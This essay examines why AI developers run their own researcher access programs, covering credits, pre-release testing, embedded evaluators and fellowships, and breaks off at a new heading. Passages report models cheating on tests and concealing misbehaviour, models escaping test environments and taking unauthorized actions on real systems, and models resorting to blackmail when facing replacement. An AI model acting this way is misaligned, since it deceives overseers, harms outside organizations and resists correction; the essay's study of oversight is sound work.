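# Why AI developers run their own researcher access programs, and what they gain from it

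## What researcher access programs offer, and who else could run them

A researcher access program gives selected people outside an AI developer free, earlier or deeper use of its models for research. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, runs several, and so does Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Some programs give a researcher a small allowance of free usage, while others bring a team of specialists into the company's offices. Fellowships such as the OpenAI Safety Fellowship are also researcher access programs. Usually the developer runs the program in-house, picking the researchers and writing the terms itself. It could leave some of that work to a broker, a body independent of the developer that selects researchers, sets terms or holds the access on their behalf. A university, a public agency or a foundation could act as a broker.

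A few organizations other than AI developers already run researcher access programs. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) compared ten academic access programs that were open on 19 September 2026. Anthropic ran four, OpenAI two, a US public agency one, and universities or a university consortium the other three. Companies often supply the resources even when they don't run the program. The University of Toronto's program distributes credits for Claude, and Stanford's distributes credits for Google's cloud. Lavinda excluded programs whose terms were covered by a nondisclosure agreement, so the count leaves out the deeper arrangements that developers negotiate in private.

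### Why outsiders need a developer's permission

Most of the strongest models are closed, meaning that the developer keeps the weights (the learned numbers that determine what a model does) on its own servers. Everyone else sends text to the model and gets text back through an application programming interface (API). When a developer publishes the weights, testers can run the model themselves. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore's AI safety institute tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, on its own platform in ten languages. Nobody outside Anthropic can do that with Claude unless Anthropic agrees. Some models, such as Claude Mythos Preview, are not for sale. Anthropic shared that model with partner organizations under confidentiality clauses. Gizmodo reported in May 2026 that Anthropic had since loosened those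 clauses so that partners can pass on what they find.

Terms of use are a second obstacle. Safety research often involves trying to make a model misbehave, which can be hard for the company to tell from an attack. OpenAI holds even the recipients of its research credits to its ordinary usage policies, and a safety researcher who thinks OpenAI suspended their account by mistake has to appeal through the help center. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, therefore calls for a safe harbor, a promise not to sue or suspend people who test a system in good faith. Developers could write this promise into their own terms without waiting for a law.

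Thorough testing is also expensive, because it puts many questions to many models and developers charge for each question. AfroBench, a test of language models that covers 64 African languages and 15 kinds of task, was run with credits from Google Cloud and OpenAI, and Adan and colleagues note that its makers built a smaller version so that others could run it more cheaply. Lack of access also affects which projects people start. *Structured Access for Third Party Research*, an older study based on interviews with AI researchers, found that some had dropped whole research agendas because they could not get a suitable model.

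### From free credits to a desk in the building

The shallowest kind of access is, in effect, money. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program gives researchers up to $1,000 in credits for using its models through the API. The credits work only on publicly available models and expire after 12 months. According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, applicants must be affiliated with a university, another research organization or a nonprofit that does research, and anyone who moves to another university has to apply again because the credits cannot be transferred. OpenAI reviews applications every March, June, September and December. Credits arrive four to six weeks after the decision, according to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program application*. Someone who applies just after the March review may therefore not have credits until late July or August.

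Anthropic's counterpart is the External Researcher Access Program, which gives free credits for research on AI safety and alignment (roughly, the study of how to make models pursue the goals people intend). The program does not cover nonpublic or experimental models. Anthropic receives thousands of applications a month and evaluates them on the first Monday of each month, according to its *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* Anthropic made Claude available to selected researchers from 2022, before the model was on sale, and at one stage asked alignment researchers only to email a plan of two or three sentences with links to their profiles and earlier work.

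Neither credit program gives researchers access that they couldn't buy. Anthropic notes in the rules of a sister program for scientists that anyone can create an account and use the Claude models through the API immediately. The credits are also small compared with what the same companies give to science in general. Anthropic offers science projects up to $50,000 in credits each, and OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026) promises free access to 100,000 researchers at selected institutions.

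Early access is different because no customer can buy it. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outside groups test checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved before its release. For example, Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a July 2026 assessment in which Apollo, an organization that tests models for deception and sabotage, compared GPT-5.6 with pre-release checkpoints. In *Early access for safety testing*, OpenAI invited safety researchers at large to apply to build new evaluations or controlled demonstrations of dangerous capabilities on its next models, but applications closed on 10 January 2025.

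A tester may also need a model with fewer safeguards, since a refusal reveals little about whether the model could have carried out a dangerous request. For an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, a "railfree" version. OpenAI also told METR about incidents inside the company and let it see the model's raw chain of thought, the text a model produces while working toward an answer. METR concluded from its own tests and the incident reports that the model sometimes cheated and concealed misbehavior.

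Access to the developer's internal records goes deeper still. In 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups, from Stanford, Oxford and METR, study roughly 250,000 conversations with Claude. The groups chose their own research questions but worked through a tool that Anthropic had built for the purpose. No outside researcher saw a raw conversation, and the data and computation stayed on the company's servers, according to Anthropic's account of the pilot.

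The most extensive form of access lets outsiders work inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, with company equipment and workspace. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November, including METR and Apollo. However, Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, judges that these agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had pledged.

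Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside evaluators need desks inside AI companies, because testing the finished model shortly before release comes too late and covers too little. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company is still using a model internally. Many depend as much on the monitoring and procedures around the model as on the model itself, and an outsider with an API key cannot see those. Apollo has an interest here, since it is one of the organizations that would get the desks, but the argument does not depend on who makes it. It also poses a problem for anyone who wants independent research, because outsiders need more cooperation from the developer the more they need to see.

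### Five decisions, and which of them a broker could take

Every arrangement described so far involves the same five decisions: who gets access, what they study, what the developer logs, what they publish, and who can end the access. In an in-house program, the developer alone makes the first decision and has at least some control over the rest. The five decisions can also be split among different parties, as they already are at the University of Toronto.

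University of Toronto's *U of T Data Sciences Institute to lead initiative* reports that Anthropic gave the university's Data Sciences Institute $1 million in Claude credits, part of a $10 million commitment to eight Canadian institutions. The institute then ran its own competition. Data Sciences Institute's *Claude API Credit Award* offers researchers up to $100,000 each, a hundred times OpenAI's maximum, and the institute appoints the committee that judges proposals. The institute adds no restrictions on how winners use the credits, but Anthropic's terms still apply. The credits go straight into the winners' accounts with Anthropic, which keeps their inputs and outputs for a period but does not train models on them.

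| Decision | In-house credit program | Toronto award | What a stronger broker could take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets in | The developer | The institute's committee | All of it |
| What they study | The developer, by choosing among proposals | The committee, within Anthropic's usage rules | Most of it; the usage rules remain |
| What the developer logs | The developer | Anthropic | Little, unless the developer agrees to store less |
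| What they publish | The researcher, under the developer's policies | The researcher, who owes the institute a talk and a short report | Most of it for public models, less where confidential material is involved |
| Who can end the access | The developer | Anthropic, through the account; the institute can recover unused credits after 12 months | Only what the developer signs away |

So a broker can easily take over choosing people and topics. It barely needs the developer to provide credits, since a foundation could buy usage at the list price and give it away. Decisions about logging and ending access are much harder to transfer, because the model runs on the developer's machines whoever pays. A broker could choose who gets early models, internal records and desks, but only the developer can provide them.

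Adan and colleagues describe this split as one between design authority and infrastructure authority. Design authority is control over what an evaluation tests and how. Infrastructure authority is control over the computing power, data, funding and model access that the evaluation runs on. They treat a philanthropic grant as infrastructure that the evaluator controls for the funded period, and a company's credits as only partly under the evaluator's control, since the company can withdraw them. Across twelve AI evaluation projects in Africa, they found that design authority without infrastructure authority never brought more than partial independence.

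That finding follows partly from their definitions, which count the ability to continue without a provider's consent as part of independence, but the cases are still informative. Masakhane, a research community that works on African languages, designed a test called Uhura in six of those languages and ran it on OpenAI and Anthropic models with free credits from OpenAI. Several co-authors worked for OpenAI. Adan and colleagues judge that the team published independently, but that losing access would have stopped the work.

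Published terms often leave these decisions open. Lavinda found no stated duration for six of the ten programs, including Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program. Adan and colleagues report that none of the commercial programs they checked discloses its rules on what researchers may publish. OpenAI seems to be a partial exception, since it tells applicants to read its sharing and publication policy before they apply.

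A developer's approval does not always guarantee access, either. Lavinda, who had won a 25-seat Claude workspace, asked a US university for permission to use it with supervised students, as the university's policy required. Eighteen days later, Lavinda had received only an automatic ticket. This is a single case, reported by the person who made the request, but it suggests a practical advantage of a broker inside the university, which could handle the award and the permission together.

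### Stated reasons, terms, effects and motives

Companies seldom say what they hope to gain from a program, and the reasons they do give are public-spirited. Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* says the company wants to "lower the barrier to entry", and its *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI* ties research access to the company's public benefit mission. OpenAI mentions supporting people with limited resources. These reasons may well be sincere, and they are compatible with others the companies leave out, such as finding people to hire.

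What a company says, what its terms allow and what it does are separate kinds of evidence, and relying on only one can mislead. Under METR's nondisclosure agreement for its work on GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that rested on nonpublic information. METR reports that it changed no conclusion, takeaway or tone because of OpenAI's review, but it also warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

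Motives can only be inferred from evidence of this sort, and a recent exchange in Britain shows how quickly people infer them. Anthropic gave METR internal data and documents for a study of how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, a letter to a parliamentary committee on the company's behalf, White (2026) explained that the material was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other AI developers. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied under the same title that this reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety.

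Byrne may be right, but the redactions don't prove it, because a company would have withheld this material whether it wanted to protect its lead or believed that faster rivals make the world more dangerous. The company's response to Byrne's next request would be slightly better evidence of its motive. The committee has asked for the unredacted report in confidence by 11 December 2026, and a confidential copy would not help rivals unless it leaked.

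## Security, speed and cost: the ordinary reasons to keep access in-house

A developer can have good reasons to run its own access program even if it doesn't want to influence research. Some of the material that outsiders handle would do damage if it leaked, and every extra organization involved takes time and money. These reasons are stronger for some kinds of access than for others, and economists have a theory that helps to sort the cases.

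### Make or buy

As a student in the early 1930s, the economist Ronald Coase wondered why companies exist if markets coordinate production so well that a business could buy every task from whoever does it best. His answer, as he recalled in *The Institutional Structure of Production* (Coase, 1991), was that using a market has costs. Someone has to discover the prices, negotiate, draw up contracts, inspect the work and settle disputes. A company keeps a task in-house when that costs less than arranging it with an outsider.

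Oliver Williamson later worked out when this is likely to happen. *Transaction Cost Economics* (Williamson, 2009) starts from the premise that nobody can foresee everything, so every complex contract has gaps. The gaps matter little if the two sides trade something generic, because either can go elsewhere. But once they have invested in things that are useful only to each other, an unexpected event leaves both stuck in the relationship, and each is tempted to exploit whatever the contract failed to cover. The more the two depend on each other, the better it is to keep the task inside one firm.

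Outsiders do the research in an access program, so the task that a developer can "make" or "buy" is the gatekeeping: choosing researchers, setting terms and managing the access. Credits for a public model are a standard product with a list price, and a contract that hands a block of them to a broker can be short, as the University of Toronto's award suggests. But only one company has a given pre-release checkpoint, it may change within weeks, and nobody can list in advance what a tester will need when the model behaves unexpectedly. A contract also cannot undo a leak, because compensation does not restore secrecy. The theory therefore gives a developer good reason to manage this kind of access directly. It is even consistent with bringing evaluators into the building, as Anthropic has done with METR.

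However, OpenAI and Anthropic also run their credit programs in-house, where the theory gives them the least reason to. One contract with a broker could cover thousands of researchers and include the screening, so the small size of a $1,000 allowance may not explain the choice. The companies may keep these programs in-house out of habit, or they may get something from them that is unrelated to security.

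Williamson warned that people can always find some transaction cost to explain an arrangement after the fact. A transaction cost explains an arrangement only if it differs between the alternatives. Coase's test also requires a firm to do the task more cheaply than another firm could, and a broker that served several developers might well do it more cheaply than any of them.

Williamson's experience as an adviser to the US Justice Department in the 1960s is also a reason not to assume the worst. He commented on a case against the bicycle maker Schwinn, which restricted what its franchised dealers could do. The department's lawyers considered the restrictions anticompetitive, but Williamson thought they might simply hold the franchise system together. The Supreme Court sided with the department, then effectively reversed itself a decade later.

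### What a broker adds

Suppose a researcher wants to test an unreleased model with some safeguards switched off. In an in-house program, the developer checks the researcher, signs a confidentiality agreement and issues a key. Now suppose a university institute holds the access on the researcher's behalf.

The institute now has the key, and probably the model's outputs on its own servers, so attackers have one more target. The developer and the institute need a contract that settles who vets the researchers, how fast the institute must report a breach and who pays if one happens. The institute then needs a matching contract with each researcher.

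Changes of plan also take longer. If the model behaves strangely, the researcher may want to see its log-probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each possible next word. The researcher has to send that request to the institute, which may have to ask the developer and amend the agreement. Losing even two days to correspondence is serious when an evaluation is short. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators had only a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

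Finally, the engineers who could fix a flaw may hear about it secondhand, so they can't simply ask the researcher who found it for the exact prompt or whether the behavior came back on a second try.

Most of these drawbacks arise only if the broker manages the access itself. If it only picks the researchers and sends their names to the developer, it never handles a key, and the researchers can talk to the engineers directly. In-house programs are also not always quick, as the wait for OpenAI's credits shows.

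A recent failure shows how involving another company can create security problems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet during tests using another company's evaluation environment, and had then entered the real systems of three organizations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traced the internet access to a misconfiguration in that environment. The models were deliberately running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards. Such a mistake seems easier to make when one company supplies the model and another supplies the test environment. But Anthropic's supplier was not uniquely careless, since OpenAI had disclosed nine days earlier that several of its own models had broken out of an isolated test environment.

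### Outside bodies are targets, and so are developers

Attackers target organizations that have access to models. METR (2026) described two incidents from the first half of the year. In March a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, behind a Google login. The researcher had used AI to write the application, and a flaw in it silently disabled the login. An attacker found the server, asked one of the agents for its API key and got it. Over the next three weeks the attacker used credits worth about $600,000.

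The developer had given METR those credits for free, which helps explain why nobody noticed. METR had no bill to watch, and at the time it could not set a spending limit on that kind of key. Its staff were also used to strange errors from large tests of unreleased models. Fortunately, the key gave access only to public models.

In May a group of attackers began probing METR's public systems and trying to trick its staff into giving up passwords. They seemed to be after money and may have wanted access to frontier models. At the time, METR had accidentally left unpublished evaluation data accessible, which by a second mistake included some outputs from sensitive models. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw. The attackers had tried the same entry point in passing, but METR found no sign that they discovered the flaw or read anything nonpublic.

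METR calls both incidents near misses. They happened even though METR takes more care over secrecy than most organizations. METR (2026) had described its precautions in February. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and gives each unreleased model an animal codename. Only the researchers working on an evaluation can see what the model wrote. New staff practice deflecting awkward questions in mock interviews, and METR has its security tested at least once a year. After the incidents, it also hired a security lead.

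A university department that wanted to hold early models for its researchers would need something similar, and much of the cost would be the same for five researchers as for fifty. That favors a few specialized bodies over many small ones, but it does not particularly favor the developers. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) records that METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to some nonpublic information about how the companies used them. The four competitors evidently judged that one outside body could hold their secrets, and METR can spread the cost of its security over all four.

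Developers' own systems can be breached. In October 2026 Cathedral, a young security startup, announced that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. According to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026), the agents got in through software that Anthropic buys from other companies for sales, human resources and IT. They reached salary details, job offers, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic confirmed access to a limited set of systems but said that the agents never reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Anthropic also said Cathedral had spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before giving up and turning to a supplier's.

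The weak spot was an outside supplier, so Anthropic's defenders could reasonably say that the intrusion supports their case. But Anthropic had trusted those suppliers with salaries and internal messages because it wanted their software. Companies often take this kind of risk when they value what an outsider provides, so the risk alone cannot explain why a developer would refuse to involve a broker. The intrusion also shows that some secrets are better protected than others. The weights stayed safe, if Anthropic's account is right, but messages about advanced models did not. Those messages could easily contain information that METR puts in its most sensitive category, such as release dates and internal incidents.

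### How depth of access trades against risk

A January 2026 paper by Charnock and colleagues sorts access to a model into three depths. Black-box access lets a tester send the model text and read its replies. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as log-probabilities, and lets the tester fine-tune the model, or train it further on their own data. White-box access exposes all of the model's internal calculations and allows more elaborate retraining.

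Deeper access allows better tests. Fine-tuning can bring out dangerous abilities that a model does not show when someone just asks. Log-probabilities show how likely a model was to give an answer, so a tester needs fewer samples to measure a behavior.

Deeper access also increases security risks. A skilled tester can work out parts of a model's architecture from its log-probabilities. A malicious one could carry out a cyberattack with help from a model that never refuses requests. Evaluators who work for several companies may unintentionally pass know-how from one to another. The developer also has to find experienced staff to set up the safeguards, and those people usually have other work.

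A developer that limits access to reduce one security risk accepts another. Testers with shallow access may miss a dangerous capability, and the developer may then release a model that it should have held back.

Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of the risk with known methods. A developer can offer some of the deeper tools through an API while the weights stay on its own servers. It can also issue accounts that expire, log who opened which file, show sensitive documents only on site, and appoint one person to deal with the evaluators. They conclude that grey-box access with substantial information about the model is "clearly within reach" for the leading companies. They are more cautious about white-box access, and found no sign that any outside evaluator had tried it on a closed model.

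This is a judgment based on published practice and on how other industries handle audits. Charnock and colleagues did not measure how often evaluators leak. METR's incidents came a few months later and do little to change that judgment, because they began with a stray key and some misfiled outputs, and expiring keys and tighter permissions are meant to limit the damage from such mistakes.

The AI developers' own trade body, the Frontier Model Forum, takes a similar position. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes approaches that member firms use or have considered. In the Forum's view, assessors should receive only the information they need, and only after showing that they can protect it. The Forum also wants well-defined scopes of work when outsiders supplement a company's own tests.

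For other purposes the Forum gives the assessor more freedom. To find out whether a safety claim holds under a different approach, the assessor develops and chooses the methods. The Forum also notes that adversarial testers can find weaknesses that a test plan agreed in advance would miss. Developers evidently do not think that security requires them to write the tests, although "use or have considered" is weaker than a commitment and the developer still decides which assessor to engage.

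### What security can justify

Hardly any of these safeguards require the developer to choose the research question. Keeping the model on the developer's servers protects the weights whatever the researcher asks. Vetting researchers keeps out people who would steal or be careless, whether or not the developer welcomes their project. A developer could therefore host the model and vet the researchers while someone else chose among the proposals.

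Clearance does need some involvement from the developer. Anthropic gives vetted cybersecurity professionals its most powerful models with fewer safeguards, and Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reports that it is expanding the program. It would be odd to ask a company to give such a model to someone it had reason to distrust. But a company that refuses someone without explanation may be keeping out a critic rather than a thief, and outsiders can't tell which. A developer with a real security objection could explain it in confidence to a broker, so its claim to a veto on security grounds is more convincing when it gives reasons.

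The case for controlling topics is weaker, though some topics are dangerous in themselves. A researcher who looks for ways around a model's safeguards may produce a list of working attacks, which needs protection. Methods can be risky too. In a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, testers deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorized actions on live systems. These concerns can justify conditions on how a researcher stores results or isolates a test, and occasionally a refusal, but they are no reason to favor one harmless topic over another. They barely apply to credits for public models, because a rejected applicant can buy the same access.

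Cost gives developers a better argument for choosing research topics themselves than security does. Deep access takes up engineers' time, so a developer can support only a few projects, and someone has to choose them. The company will prefer the ones it expects to be useful. But a shortage of staff limits only the number of projects. If there were four places, a broker could fill them without taking up any more of the engineers' time.

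Of the three reasons, security has the least to do with what researchers conclude. A thief gains little from learning that a model sometimes cheats on its tests. The secret is usually a detail, such as a working attack or a fact about an unreleased design, and a developer can ask researchers to remove it without changing the finding. This is harder when the secret is the main evidence for the conclusion, as in METR's study of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic.

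## Access programs as a hiring channel

An access program also lets a developer get to know people it might hire. This benefit has little to do with secrecy, so it could explain why companies keep some programs in-house even where a leak would do no harm. It explains fellowships much better than free credits, because a company's staff work with a fellow for months, while a company that pays for $1,000 of API usage learns little about the researcher beyond what is in the application.

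### What a trial reveals

In an interview, an applicant can describe past research and solve problems someone else chose, but much of a researcher's job is deciding what to try next when nobody knows the answer. An interviewer can't see how the applicant copes with three weeks of failed experiments, or whether they check a surprising result for bugs before sharing it. Published papers are of limited help, because many have several authors and a reader can't tell who had the ideas.

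A mentor can see how a fellow works. Suppose a fellow is testing whether a model hides information from its overseers, and the first run suggests that it does. The fellow rewords the prompts, tries again and finds that the effect disappears. The mentor may well count this in the fellow's favor, even though the final paper may not mention it.

The fellow also learns how to use the developer's tools and whether the team is good to work in. If either side is disappointed, they can let the fellowship end, whereas an employer who had hired the same person after an interview would have to dismiss them. The fellow still takes a risk, perhaps by leaving a job or pausing a degree for a few months' stipend.

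Other employers can't easily find out what the mentor knows about the fellow. They can read the fellow's paper and ask for a reference, but the host can make an offer before the paper is finished.

How much of this a developer would lose by using a broker depends on the broker's role. If the broker only chose the fellows, the developer could still watch them work, but it could no longer favor applicants who looked like future employees. If the broker also supplied the mentors, the developer would have to judge fellows by their papers and references, as other employers do. A developer that wants to recruit therefore has more reason to keep control of mentoring than of selection.

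### The Anthropic and OpenAI fellowships

Anthropic designed its Fellows Program for engineers and researchers who were interested in AI safety but unsure how to move into it. In the year before it announced the program, the company had completed about a dozen projects with outside collaborators, so the program formalized something its researchers already did. Fellows were not employees, but Anthropic originally offered them $2,100 a week for six months of full-time work, plus about $10,000 a month per fellow for computing and other research costs.

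The program has since become shorter and more generous. It now lasts four months, and Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* puts the total stipend at a little more than $65,000. The computing budget is about $15,000 a month. Applicants must first pass a reference check, technical assessments, interviews and a research discussion, so the fellowship adds a much longer test to the ordinary interview process instead of replacing it.

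Anthropic's mentors pitch project ideas, and the fellows choose among them and shape the project with the mentor, aiming for a public result such as a paper. According to Anthropic, more than 200 fellows have taken part since early 2025, and over 65% have published work from the fellowship. Over 35% of fellows from past cohorts went on to join Anthropic full-time to work on AI safety. At that rate, 200 fellows would mean at least 70 hires, although some of the 200 may not have finished yet.

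At current rates, the stipend and computing budget come to about $125,000 per fellow. If 35% join Anthropic, it spends roughly $360,000 per hire, not counting mentors' time. That would be a high price for recruitment alone, but Anthropic also benefits from the fellows' research, whether or not it hires them. One fellow developed a method that needs only a handful of example attacks to block whole classes of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. The method became a key part of the protections for models that Anthropic places at its third safety level. Other fellows built AI agents that found $4.6 million worth of vulnerabilities in smart contracts, programs that handle money on a blockchain.

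OpenAI (2026) announced its Safety Fellowship in April as a pilot to support independent research and "develop the next generation of talent". The fellowship runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. Fellows receive a monthly stipend, computing support and API credits, and work closely with OpenAI mentors. By the end, each must produce something substantial, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset. They do not get access to OpenAI's internal systems.

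Without internal access, OpenAI's fellows will learn less about how the company works and have fewer secrets to leak, but their mentors can still judge how they do research. OpenAI reviews the applications and provides the mentors, while Constellation, a center for AI safety research in Berkeley, handles some of the logistics. Fellows can work there or remotely, and applicants send their questions to a Constellation address. This arrangement is roughly consistent with OpenAI wanting to get to know the fellows without needing to run their office. It is too early to say how many of them it will hire.

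### When a researcher hopes for a job

Anthropic mentions its hiring rate on the page where it invites applications, so fellows know that a job may follow. This creates a conflict of interest, because a fellow who wants an offer has a reason to please the company, which could distort their judgment. An outside evaluator who might like to work there in a few years has the same conflict.

Economists have studied this problem at credit rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. Investors rely on the ratings, but the analysts who write them often take jobs with firms they have rated or with investment banks. After the 2008 financial crisis, many people blamed this revolving door for inflated ratings. *The Job Rating Game* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2019) quotes Barney Frank, a former member of Congress, as saying that criticizing a firm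 and then hoping it would hire you "goes against what we know about human nature".

A high rating for a future employer may be deserved rather than biased, so *Revolving doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) used other rating agencies as a benchmark. The method, difference-in-differences, measures whether the gap between two ratings changes. Suppose an analyst usually rates a firm one step higher than the benchmark agency does. If the gap grows to two steps shortly before the analyst joins that firm, the extra step counts as inflation. A real improvement in the firm's finances would not widen the gap, because the benchmark agency would raise its rating too.

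Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia found that analysts inflated the ratings of their future employers. They found no sign that the same analysts inflated the ratings of other firms, so general optimism or carelessness is an unlikely explanation. Comparisons with market measures of credit quality also indicated that the inflated ratings had become less informative.

*The job rating game* (Kempf, 2020) looked at securitized finance, in which banks pool loans such as mortgages and sell them as securities. Kempf linked individual analysts' ratings to their later careers and found that the investment banks that underwrote these securities hired accurate analysts more often. If banks reward accuracy, an analyst who hopes to work for one has a reason to get the ratings right.

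The two studies can both be right, although they seem to point in opposite directions. ProMarket reports that in Kempf's data, analysts who later moved to a bank did no worse on average when they rated that bank's securities. But during their last year at the rating agency Moody's, their ratings of those securities began to get worse just before they left. So the hope of a good career may make analysts more careful for years, and being close to getting a particular job may then make them more lenient.

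How much of this applies to AI depends on whether an employer can tell when work is accurate. Borrowers eventually repay or default, so a bank can later see which analysts were right. Much of what fellows do is similarly easy to check. One group at Anthropic built and released a method for tracing some of the steps a model takes toward an answer, and other researchers have used it to test their own hypotheses. A fellow who hopes for a job has a strong incentive to make such a method work.

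Judgments about risk, by contrast, are hard to check. If an evaluator concludes that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, nobody may find out for years whether that was right, and if catastrophes are rare, even a reckless conclusion usually won't be proved wrong. An employer that sincerely wants careful people would struggle to tell them from agreeable ones. The incentive Kempf identified is therefore probably weakest for the people who judge a developer's safety claims.

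How much the pressure to please matters also depends on whom the research is for. A rated firm wants investors to see a high rating, but a company that asks a fellow to look for flaws usually wants the fellow to find some. In one project from the Anthropic program, fellows put 16 models from several developers into simulated companies, where the models could send emails and read sensitive information. When faced with replacement or a conflict between goals, some models from different developers resorted to harmful behavior, including blackmail. The finding reflected badly on the industry, but a fellow could please a mentor by discovering it. The pressure would be more worrying if the results contradicted a mentor's favorite theory or a safety claim that the company had already published.

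Even then, few people would falsify data. A researcher might skip an experiment likely to cause trouble, or write "limited evidence" where a stranger would have written "evidence". Such choices are hard to detect. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia could detect lenient ratings because other agencies had rated the same firms, but outside evaluators of AI seldom see the same internal material as one another. OpenAI now has four assessors, but Mowshowitz notes that each will have its own focus.

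### When an organization hopes for a deal

One of the four is Goodfire, a startup that studies what happens inside AI models. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders, including CEO Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times then. Goodfire reportedly declined to sell because it thought it could be more valuable on its own. OpenAI named it an assessor in November.

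The talks were partly about people. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire. Buying a company is one way to hire its whole staff, and an assessment lets the potential buyer see them at work first.

An organization that might sell itself has the same reason to be agreeable as a researcher who wants a job, and far more money at stake. Goodfire turned down billions of dollars, which is some evidence that it doesn't intend to sell, but its owners could change their minds, particularly if offered more. Goodfire also has a conflict that may push in the other direction, because Anthropic is one of its backers. An assessor with a stake in OpenAI's success and an investor that competes with OpenAI could be too kind or too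 harsh, and outsiders would find it hard to tell which.

The conflict matters less if Goodfire is a supplier. Its main task is to monitor and debug OpenAI's training runs, and its assessments are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. A client gains nothing from a contractor that hides bugs, so Goodfire has good reason to be honest with OpenAI in private. The risk is that the public will treat its published findings as an independent assessment.

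Conflicts like these have familiar remedies. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes "conflict disclosures & cool off periods" among the protocols for its assessors. A conflict disclosure tells people about an interest so that they can allow for it. A cooling-off period bars someone from moving between two roles for a time, for example from assessing a company to working for it. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its assessment, but OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends and may check them for conflicts of interest. This screening protects OpenAI from assessors with ties to a rival, but it does less to address the public's concern that an assessor may be too friendly to OpenAI.

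The rating studies suggest that a fairly short cooling-off period could help, because the bias appeared shortly before people changed jobs. A delay makes researchers less likely to be negotiating a salary while writing a report. But a very long delay could put good researchers off evaluation work, and it would weaken the incentive to build a reputation for accuracy in the hope of a later job.

Since 2010, US law has required credit rating agencies to disclose when an analyst leaves for a firm the analyst helped rate, and to review the earlier ratings for signs of favoritism. Evaluators could do the same when a colleague joins a developer. But the evidence behind an embedded assessment may remain inside the developer, so the review would need the cooperation of the company that had just hired the assessor.

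None of this addresses an acquisition unless the rules cover organizations as well as individuals. If OpenAI bought Goodfire, all of Goodfire's staff would change employers at once. A comparable rule for companies would forbid acquisition talks during an assessment and for some time afterward.

### Whether fellowships enlarge the field

Defenders of fellowships reasonably reply that there are too few safety researchers and these programs train more. Anthropic does not require fellows to have a doctorate, published papers or experience in machine learning, and some successful fellows came from physics, mathematics and cybersecurity. Most fellows publish their work, so people outside Anthropic benefit too. Those who join Anthropic afterward work on safety full-time, so they remain in the field.

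Anthropic reports that it has supported "many more" fellows in working full-time on safety at other organizations, but it does not give a number or name the organizations. Some fellows may have joined nonprofits that evaluate Anthropic's models, and others may have joined rival developers. Both would count as growth for the safety field, but only those who joined nonprofits would increase the number of people who can scrutinize the industry from outside.

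The effect on that supply also depends on what the fellows would have done otherwise. In a hypothetical group of 100 fellows, 35 join Anthropic and 20 join independent organizations. If only 10 would have found independent work without the program, the independent organizations have gained 10 people. If 30 would have, they have lost 10, even though more people now work on safety overall. Anthropic has not published the figures needed to do this calculation for the real program. It could fill part of the gap by reporting, without names, what kind of organization employed each fellow a year later.

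The field could train more researchers without putting a developer in charge. A broker could run a fellowship with mentors from several companies and nonprofits, which would give fellows more than one possible employer to impress. Each company would lose its head start in hiring, but that wouldn't hurt the field.

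## How choosing researchers and topics shapes the research agenda

A developer that chooses which researchers get access influences what they study, even if it never tells anyone what to do. It can announce which topics it wants and pick the applicants whose plans it likes. It can also release methods and tools that make some projects much easier than others.

### Published topics

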